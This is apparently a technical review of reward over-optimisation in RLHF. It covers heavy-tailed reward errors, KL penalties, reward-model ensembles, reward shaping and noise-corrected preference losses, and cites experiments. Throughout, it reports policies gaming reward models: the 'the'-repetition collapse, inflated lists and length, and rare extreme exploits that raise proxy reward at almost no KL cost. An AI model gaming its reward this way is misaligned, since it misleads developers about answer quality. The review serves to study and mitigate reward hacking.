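The error distribution has a light tail if the chance of an error above t falls at least as fast as some exponential curve as t grows. Normal and exponential errors both have light tails. A standard normal error exceeds 10 in about one answer in 10²³, and an exponential error with mean 1 does so in about one in 22,000. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², the tail is heavy, and one answer in 100 has an error above 10.

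A language model with a limited answer length can give only finitely many answers, so its reward has a maximum and cannot, strictly speaking, have a heavy tail. The theorems are still relevant in practice if the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

### High reward at almost no KL cost

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy except that it gives extreme answers slightly more often. Let q be the reference policy's chance of an error above t. The new policy raises this chance to p and scales the probability of all such answers by the same factor. Its KL divergence from the reference is

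KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let p = c/t for some fixed c. The extra answers all have errors above t, so the mean error rises by at least about c. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t increases. We can choose c as large as we like, so the gain in proxy reward has no upper limit.

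If reward errors exceed t with probability 1/t², the reference policy produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million answers. Raising that rate to one in a thousand increases the KL divergence by about 0.0105 nats and the mean error by about 20 points, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000 under this tail. Even with a KL coefficient λ of 100, the penalty would be about 1 point against a gain of 20. Raising the rate of errors above 100 million to one in 100,000 would add 2,000 points to the mean error and only 0.00024 nats to the KL divergence.

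When errors are light-tailed, raising their mean substantially requires a large KL divergence. An increase of 20 takes at least 200 nats for a standard normal error and about 17 nats for an exponential error with mean 1.

The same limit applies to true quality. If quality is normally distributed, a policy 0.0105 nats from the reference can improve average quality by at most 0.15 standard deviations, however high its proxy reward. The largest possible improvement approaches zero as the KL divergence does.

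The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because the normalising constant is infinite for every λ and the penalised objective has no maximum.

Training may still not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case quality could still improve. They were more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy under this constraint gains more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so it may sacrifice quality for more extreme exploits.

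In one PPO experiment, a reward model based on Pythia 1B served as true quality, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers introduced the error deliberately, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the collapse.

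### What light tails guarantee, and when

The paper also proves an opposite result. If error and quality are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality under the optimal policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero. A short argument explains why. The optimal policy weights each answer by

exp((X + Z)/λ) = exp(X/λ) · exp(Z/λ).

When X and Z are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of quality. At any λ, the policy's answers are therefore as good as with a perfect reward model, and the error only increases the KL divergence. If X and Z are both standard normal and λ is 0.5, average quality rises by 2 with or without the error, but the error moves the policy 4 nats from the reference instead of 2.

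(An exponential tail counts as light but is not light enough for this argument at every λ. With an exponential error of mean 1, the average of exp(Z/λ) is infinite once λ is 1 or less, and no optimal policy exists. Normal errors avoid the problem.)

The shape of the tail also matters without a KL penalty. Suppose quality is standard normal and a developer keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The table gives the average quality of those answers for two kinds of independent error.

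| Proxy reward above | Average quality, standard normal error | Average quality, error above t with probability 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, quality rises and then falls back towards the average of all answers, because a score near 100 comes far more often from an ordinary answer with a large error than from an answer good enough to account for much of the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves both patterns under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. In simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, quality kept rising when the error was normal. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, quality peaked between about 100 and 1,000 samples, even though it varied twice as much as the error.

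Quality in the last column falls only to the average because the error is independent of quality. Real reward errors probably depend on quality, in which case quality can fall much further. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about this result, pointed out that the outcome then depends mostly on the quality of the answers with extremely large errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, called the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm, and proved that the tail of the error decides which applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. When quality and error are jointly normal with mean zero, average quality at a high proxy reward m is about

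m · (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z)).

They conclude that dependence does not change the basic pattern when both tails are light, but they assume that quality varies more than error. Without that assumption, the numerator can be negative. Suppose the error has variance 4, quality has variance 1 and their covariance is −1.5, so the reward model tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. Each extra point of proxy reward then lowers expected quality by a quarter of a point, even though both tails are light.

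In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed, quality averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the largest errors occur on the worst answers. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t², answers with a proxy reward above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. With the lighter tail 1/t³, the average drops to about 0.000001, because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a bad answer.

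### What tests on reward models found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 2 7B-chat at its normal sampling temperature and scored these with Starling.

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier on the plot that tests for an exponential tail. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts because a policy that writes random tokens poorly represents a real starting policy.

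Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so they also ran an adversarial search that changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for a typical Llama text, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and raise average reward by only about 0.02. If rewards are normally distributed, the same divergence could raise average reward by about five standard deviations.

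These tests measured the proxy reward, which can have a light tail even when the error has a heavy one. Suppose an answer has a true quality of minus one million, perhaps because its advice is disastrous, and the reward model gives it an ordinary score of 3. The error is about a million, but it can't be detected from the distribution of scores. The proxy's upper tail can be light while the error's is heavy only if quality has a heavy lower tail, with very bad answers that get ordinary scores. The researchers thought this unlikely. They also could not search every token sequence, and they suggested that the reward models in OpenAI's 2022 experiments might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

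Newer evidence is limited but supports the same conclusion for ordinary answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. The paper's own proxy, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF, also looked light-tailed.

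The result was different when they trained a policy to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, with meaningless token patterns. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from a second reward model, used as a proxy for quality, rose and then fell. The heavy tail appeared in the rewards for answers from a policy already exploiting the reward model, whereas the theorem concerns answers from the reference policy. A light tail at the start of training therefore does not guarantee a light tail later, which matters if a developer then makes the current policy the new reference.

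In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy if many answers scored close to 1. Their result shows that prompts differ in how common high scores are, and provides little evidence about extreme errors.

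### Bounding the reward or changing the penalty

A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward. If the reward cannot exceed 10, raising the chance of some extreme answer to one in a thousand adds at most 0.01 to the mean. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most B/λ, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this order.

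The limit has to apply to each answer's reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers a developer who instead caps the benefit from a higher average reward. A few answers with extreme rewards can still raise the average enough to approach that cap with almost no increase in KL divergence, so the policies that maximise the objective are again close to the reference policy and no better than it.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed σ(r̂ − r̂_ref) as the reward, where r̂_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer would be preferred to the reference. It rises fastest when the two answers score about the same and flattens as the new answer's lead grows, so a lead of 5 points gives a reward of 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995.

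Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on UltraFeedback, and DeepSeek-V3 compared its responses with those of the model before PPO. After one pass through the data, the reshaped reward gave a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for the ordinary reward. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0 per cent. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0.0 per cent, probably because those limits rise with the scores.

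The comparison understates how well the ordinary reward can perform, because it uses the policy from the end of training, after its quality had collapsed. It also does not show that the reshaped reward works by removing heavy tails. Very large rewards also destabilise the network that predicts scores in PPO, and reshaping may help by preventing this. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no such network. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so a KL penalty did give some protection against this reward model's errors.

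Bounding the reward limits how much an error can raise it, but an overrated answer can still rank first, and the bound discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. If a developer clips that reward, a ruinous loss gets the same reward as a moderate one. Wang and colleagues show that, if the learned scores are correct, the best bounded reward gives the maximum, B, to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it, with a separate threshold for each prompt. If the scores are wrong, a bad answer that just passes the threshold gets the full reward.

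Zhang and colleagues kept the reward unbounded and changed the penalty. They replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

log E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^α ] / (α − 1).

Because of the power α, large increases in an answer's probability raise the Rényi divergence much more than the KL divergence. In the earlier example, the policy made errors above 10,000 about 100,000 times more likely. The KL divergence was 0.0105 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6.

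To test the idea, they raised the size of each proxy reward to the power 6, 8 or 10, which creates heavy tails without changing the ranking of answers. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. However, their theorem limits only how far the proxy reward can rise, so it does not guarantee better answers when reward errors depend on answer quality.

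### From noisy labels to extreme errors

Preference noise does not produce heavy-tailed reward errors by itself. A label records only which answer won, so a wrong label can reverse a comparison but cannot indicate that one answer is vastly better. Random flips shrink the learned reward gaps when labels are plentiful, and early stopping limits how much a wrong label can inflate a reward when they are scarce.

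Extreme errors can arise when a reward model scores text unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a few wrong labels lead the model to give a false bonus of 0.1 for each exclamation mark, and the reference policy writes more than k exclamation marks with probability 0.5^k. The error then has a light tail, and the chance that it exceeds 100 points is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. If the bonus is instead 0.1 times the cube of the number of exclamation marks, the tail is heavy, and about one answer in 1,000 has an error above 100. The two bonuses are identical for answers with a single exclamation mark, so labels on such answers would fit both equally well.

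In this example, more label noise might make the false bonus larger, but the shape of the tail depends on how the network extrapolates and how often the reference policy produces unusual text. A network trained on correct labels could make the same mistake if the data contained few exclamation marks. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied the flip rate, so their experiments do not show how much label noise adds to extreme errors. Cleaner labels on ordinary answers would shrink the bonus for one exclamation mark, but annotators would have to compare answers with ten exclamation marks to find out how the network scores them.

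## Combining several reward models trained on noisy labels

A reward model can badly overrate text unlike its training data, and the error can't be detected from its score alone. A second reward model, trained from a different random starting point, may score the same text quite differently, in which case at least one of the scores must be wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether using such disagreement within an ensemble (a group of reward models) can prevent over-optimisation.

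### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues repeated OpenAI's 2022 design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm supplied the gold reward, and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers made two copies of the gold model's 46,000 labels and flipped 25 per cent of the labels in one of them.

Each ensemble had five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, including the flipped ones. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

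The researchers combined the k scores r̂₁, …, r̂ₖ of an answer in three ways:

- the mean, r̄ = (r̂₁ + … + r̂ₖ) / k
- the minimum, min(r̂₁, …, r̂ₖ)
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − c · (1/k) · Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − r̄)², where c sets the strength of the penalty.

The three rules can each choose a different answer. In this example, c is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
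|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | **2.0** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.2 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | **1.52** |

Taking the mean selects A because of a single very high score, the kind of error a policy would exploit. Taking the minimum avoids A but also rejects C because of a single low score. The variance penalty lowers A's score a lot and C's only a little.

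The minimum and the variance, unlike the mean, make sense only if the reward models share a zero point, which preference labels do not provide. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, the minimum would never use its scores. To correct for this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

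### Results with and without flipped labels

Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. When no labels were flipped, all three rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model. When 25 per cent were flipped, the improvement was up to about 75 per cent (70 in the abstract). They saw no over-optimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty in either case, but they did with the mean when labels were noisy.

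Percentage gains in a reward depend on where zero falls on its scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single reward model's choice about 58 per cent of the time under all three rules. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, this win rate was 72 per cent for the mean and 74 per cent for the variance penalty. Most of the benefit in best-of-n therefore came from averaging, and the penalty added little.

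The variance penalty mattered more with PPO. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained on the ensemble mean won 56 per cent of comparisons against policies trained on single models, and those trained with the variance penalty won 63 per cent. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it under either rule without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. In a run of 10,000 PPO steps, more than three times the usual number, the ensembles with a small KL penalty remained stable.

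The variance among the five scores helps explain the difference. It was much higher from the start when the labels were noisy. During PPO on the mean, it grew about 2.5 times, so the policy was moving towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 per cent.

These experiments also support the earlier evidence that label noise makes answer quality peak sooner. Like Dubois and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to observe under best-of-n when no labels were flipped. Some individual reward models were still over-optimised, but their validation losses did not predict which ones.

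All of these results rely on the gold model's scores. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. Policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty did not repeat themselves, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

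### What disagreement can and cannot detect

Suppose each reward model's error on an answer is S + Dᵢ. The part S is the same for all the models, and the Dᵢ are independent, with variance v. The mean of k models then has the error

S + (D₁ + … + Dₖ) / k.

The second part has variance v/k, so using five models reduces it to a fifth. The expected variance among the scores is v(k − 1)/k, which does not depend on S. If all five reward models give padding a false bonus of 0.5, then taking the mean, taking the minimum or penalising variance does not remove it.

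Random initialisation contributes to the Dᵢ. Where the training data contain little information about an answer, its score depends heavily on the network's starting weights and on which examples came last in training. Label noise makes both factors matter more, because it shrinks the reward gaps that reflect real preferences and gives the networks random patterns to fit.

But a flipped label in every member's training data can also contribute to S. In Zhu and colleagues' bandit, a rare option gets an unbounded reward if its only comparison is wrongly labelled in its favour. Five reward models trained to convergence on that dataset would all make this mistake, whatever their seeds, so they would not disagree about it. Giving each model a separate part of the data would confine the wrong label to one of them. But each model would then have less data, and Coste and colleagues trained every model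 on the full dataset because smaller datasets gave worse reward models.

### Different pretraining seeds

The members of an ensemble may share mistakes if they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Two tasks used the human labels in TL;DR and HH-RLHF. In the third, the reward model scored whether a summary was consistent with its source.

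Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on validation data, but they often gave different answers the highest score. When two 3-billion-parameter models scored 16 summaries, they ranked the same one first 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40 per cent if they did not.

The researchers then used one of these models to pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its choice with the others. The chosen summary beat a random one by 2.21 points on the model's own scores, by 1.96 on the scores of reward models from the same pretrained network, and by 1.68 on the scores of those from other networks. Comparison with models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as comparison with models that had different pretraining. For the same reason, the researchers suggest that Anthropic's earlier test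 with two reward models may have understated the problem.

Ensembles also performed better when their members were pretrained differently. In the next table, each answer was selected by averaging the ensemble's five scores. The table shows how often an 11-billion-parameter T5 reward model preferred that answer to one from the starting policy.

| Reward model (3 billion parameters each) | TL;DR, best of 64 | HH-RLHF, best of 32 |
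|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

A language model that had not seen the preference data also judged the answers. Its judgments confirmed that ensembles beat single models, but on HH-RLHF the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant.

Coste and colleagues had recommended ensembles partly because fine-tuning several copies of a network takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. The most effective ensembles lose this advantage because each member is pretrained separately, with a different seed. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each had a win rate of 85.0 per cent, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model, which has slightly fewer parameters than the five combined.

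*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work on ensembles that need less compute. In one design, several scoring layers share a pretrained network. In the other, each member adds a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the shared network. LoRA adapters worked better than separate scoring layers. In both designs, the members are likely to share the pretrained network's mistakes.

### Reward hacks that survived

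In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the gold reward fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. But the policy over-optimised even these ensembles when they used the smallest reward models. On TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the gold reward from −0.32 to −0.87. The independent judge's scores also showed declines that the T5 judge's scores did not, probably because the T5 judge was trained on the same labels as the ensemble.

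Several faults persisted because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the HH-RLHF data, but about half of the policy's answers after training on the ensemble. Summaries on TL;DR doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

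Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, which explains the direction of those two changes but not the preference for lists, which was absent from the data. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Adding members would not correct this, nor would it correct an error shared by all the human raters.

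### Doubting individual updates

Newer methods try to detect unreliable scores without training several reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the sign of the advantage, which here is an answer's reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the sign is wrong, training makes a better-than-average answer less likely or a worse-than-average answer more likely.

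Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign flipped. For answer j, this distance is

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where Aⱼ is the advantage, hⱼ contains the answer's features in the final layer, and h̄ is the average of those features over the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of the error it guards against.

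Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at distance 1 from the group's average features and the second is at distance 10. Then Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With ε = 0.1, the first answer keeps 80 per cent of its advantage. The second answer's advantage is multiplied by −1, so training makes that answer less likely despite its high score.

The researchers tested the method on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, using labels from a gold model. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's answers that the gold judge preferred to a reference answer. The ensemble had three smaller reward models and used the variance penalty.

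| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings and no better than ordinary training in the sixth. It helped most when reward models were small or trained on few comparisons. It still needed a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed when the KL coefficient was 0.001. The researchers tuned every method by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold judge could not do.

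### An ensemble without a reward model

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train an ensemble of policies with DPO, each on a separate part of the preference data, using LoRA adapters to save memory. After a correction that puts the members' probabilities on a common scale, the combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest one any member gives it.

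Ignoring that correction, suppose one member policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 71, 14 and 14 per cent after rescaling. The combined policy favours the answer on which both members agree. In practice, it samples an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that answer divided by that member's probability for it. In this example, it accepts 70 per cent of samples, and it would accept fewer if the members disagreed more.

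Each member of the ensemble is trained on a separate part of the data, so a single wrong label can affect only one member. For a finite set of prompts and answers, the method has a guarantee like that of pessimistic estimation, which requires good data only on the answers of the policy one hopes to match. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks that share features between answers. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

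### When pessimism is too strong

Pessimism can also penalise good answers. If five reward models have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, their minimum is on average about 1.2 points below their mean. An excellent but unusual answer, on which the models disagree, can therefore score below a mediocre familiar one. The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean, with a variance of about 0.45 instead of 0.2. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall and that the mean was usually the best or close to it.

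The problem is more severe in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which prepares for the worst reward error within a set limit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the scores for a prompt to be wrong by a total of δ points across all its answers. The worst error for a policy takes all δ points from its most frequent answer, so DRO maximises

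Σᵢ πᵢ r̂ᵢ − δ · maxᵢ πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the probability of answer i. The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 4, the best DRO policy gives each answer a probability of one third and so ignores the reward model entirely.

The researchers instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy they could have chosen had they known the errors. An error that makes every policy look bad then matters less than one that makes the wrong policy look best. In the same example, this rule gives the three answers probabilities of 58, 33 and 8 per cent. If the scores were correct, the expected reward would be 1.5, compared with 1 under DRO. For training, the researchers turn the rule into a reward bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, and allow for larger errors as the policy moves away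 from the reference.

They compared the methods on HH-RLHF prompts, using a policy with half a billion parameters and a separate reward model to measure gold reward. The peak gain in gold reward was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with DRO. The two ensemble methods also did worse than PPO, with gains of 0.94 for the mean and 1.00 for the variance penalty. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, so the regret method's advantage depended on details of its design.

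Comparing methods at their peaks assumes that developers know when to stop optimising, so it leaves out much of the benefit of preventing later decline. Coste and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models at the end of optimisation, when many of the single models had already over-optimised. This difference can explain part of the conflict between the two results, but in Ono and colleagues' experiments the ensemble sometimes did worse than ordinary training even at the end. Neither of the 2026 comparisons added label flips in its main experiments, so they do not show whether ensembles would do better relative to ordinary training if the labels were noisier.

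## Correcting for wrong labels in the training loss

Developers can use ensembles to catch mistakes a reward model has already learned. They can also adjust the loss during training to account for labels that may be wrong. If they know the flip rate and it is the same for every pair, a small change to the loss makes training on noisy labels equivalent, on average, to training on correct ones.

### The corrected loss

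Let g be the learned score of the answer that a label favours minus the score of the other answer. The usual loss on the label is L(g) = −log σ(g), and the loss on the opposite label would be L(−g). For a flip rate of ε, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) · L(g) − ε · L(−g) ] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let A be the loss on the correct label for some pair and B the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the corrected loss is [ (1 − ε)A − εB ] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is wrong, and A and B change places. The average over the two cases is

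[ (1 − ε)²A − ε(1 − ε)B + ε(1 − ε)B − ε²A ] / (1 − 2ε) = A.

The B terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. So noisy labels give any reward model the same expected loss as correct labels would.

This argument requires neither the logistic function nor a separate reward model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) replaces g with DPO's implicit reward gap and trains the policy directly on the corrected loss.

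### What the correction costs

The correction removes a bias, but it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. At a flip rate ε of 25 per cent, it in effect counts a recorded win as 1.5 wins and a recorded loss as −0.5, instead of 1 and 0. At 40 per cent, the values are 3 and −2. The average is correct, but the values vary more, so training still needs as many extra labels as calculated earlier. For close pairs, n comparisons still give only about as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² unflipped ones, which is a quarter of n at 25 per cent flips and 4 per cent of n at 40.

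Label flips reduce the effective sample size more for pairs in which one answer is strongly preferred. If the better answer would win 90 per cent of unflipped labels, a 25 per cent flip rate cuts the effective sample size to about 11 per cent of the number of labels collected. At a flip rate of 50 per cent, the correction formula divides by zero, and no other correction could work either, because the labels are random and carry no information about which answer is better.

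*Provably Robust DPO* finds the same relationship between label noise and the amount of data needed. For a simplified class of policies with d parameters, its bound on the shortfall from the best policy is of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where n is the number of preference pairs and ε is the probability that a label is flipped. To keep the bound constant as ε rises, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

The developer also has to know ε. For HH-RLHF, the published agreement rate implied 25 or 37 per cent, depending on how far one trusts the researchers' own labels. If the true rate is 25 per cent and the developer corrects for 37, every preference probability ends up 1.9 times as far from 0.5 as it should be. An answer that should win 80 per cent of comparisons then gets a corrected win rate of 108 per cent, which no finite reward gap can fit. Rates estimated from agreement also include uncertainty about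 near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, so correcting for the whole rate would overcorrect.

A further problem appears when labels are scarce. For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

L(g) − g · ε/(1 − 2ε).

The second term keeps falling as the gap grows, so the loss on a single label has no lower limit. In the earlier example, a gap that depended on one label took about 150 passes to exceed 5 with the ordinary loss, but it takes only 8 with the corrected loss at ε = 0.25. The correction is right on average over many labels, but it increases the harm from a wrong label when the gap depends on that label alone.

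### Smoothing, relabelling and filtering

Label smoothing uses the same two losses but adds them:

(1 − α) · L(g) + α · L(−g).

This simplifies to L(g) + αg, so it penalises large gaps, whereas the corrected loss rewards them. The table compares both losses with ordinary training when 25 per cent of labels are flipped, ε and α are both 0.25, and the true reward gap is 2.2.

| Loss | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Gap learned from many labels | Gap learned from one label |
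|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | infinite |
| Corrected | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Smoothed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

Smoothing guards against a single wrong label, but it shrinks well-measured gaps even further than the flipped labels did. Iterative data smoothing is meant to avoid this by smoothing more for answers that are rarely compared. Smoothing seems to have little effect on ranking. In tests by Duan, Rong and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, 2026), it changed accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.6 points in either direction, for two small Gemma models and two dataset sizes.

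Relabelling requires a way to tell which labels are wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used preference strength, the score gap within each pair averaged over ten reward models. Training on only the 20 per cent of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse on validation data. When the researchers flipped those labels, the model learned useful preferences from the same pairs. It learned almost nothing from the next 20 per cent, with accuracy near chance.

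This pattern makes sense if most labels in the lowest group and about half in the next were wrong. Flipping a group's labels changes its error rate from w to 1 − w, so it helps only when w is above one half. For example, if a quarter of all labels are wrong, including 80 per cent of those in the lowest fifth, flipping that fifth reduces the overall error rate from 25 to 13 per cent.

Filtering drops suspect pairs instead, which is safer when their labels are close to coin tosses. But a reward model's disagreement with a label is evidence of an error only if the reward model is right. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 10 per cent of pairs, the reward model has learned to favour length, and annotators label three-quarters of these pairs correctly. The filter then removes all the correct labels on these pairs and leaves only wrong ones, which give the retrained reward model no evidence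 against its preference for length. Flipping the suspect labels would strengthen that preference. Keeping only the easiest pairs doesn't help either. In *Secrets of RLHF*, the tenth of pairs with the highest preference strength was not the best subset to train on.

### Filtering by comparison with similar answers

Since flip rates vary from pair to pair, a single ε will overcorrect some labels and undercorrect others. Three methods from 2026 try to avoid using a single ε.

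SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, so that a wrong label will usually clash with its neighbours. It works with individual answers labelled good or bad, not with comparisons. Optimal transport is a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here it matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. Matching the label of answer i to the prediction for answer j costs

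‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + loss(label i, prediction j),

where z is a fixed numerical representation of each text. The method matches only a share κ of the data, leaves out the most expensive labels and trains on the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags.

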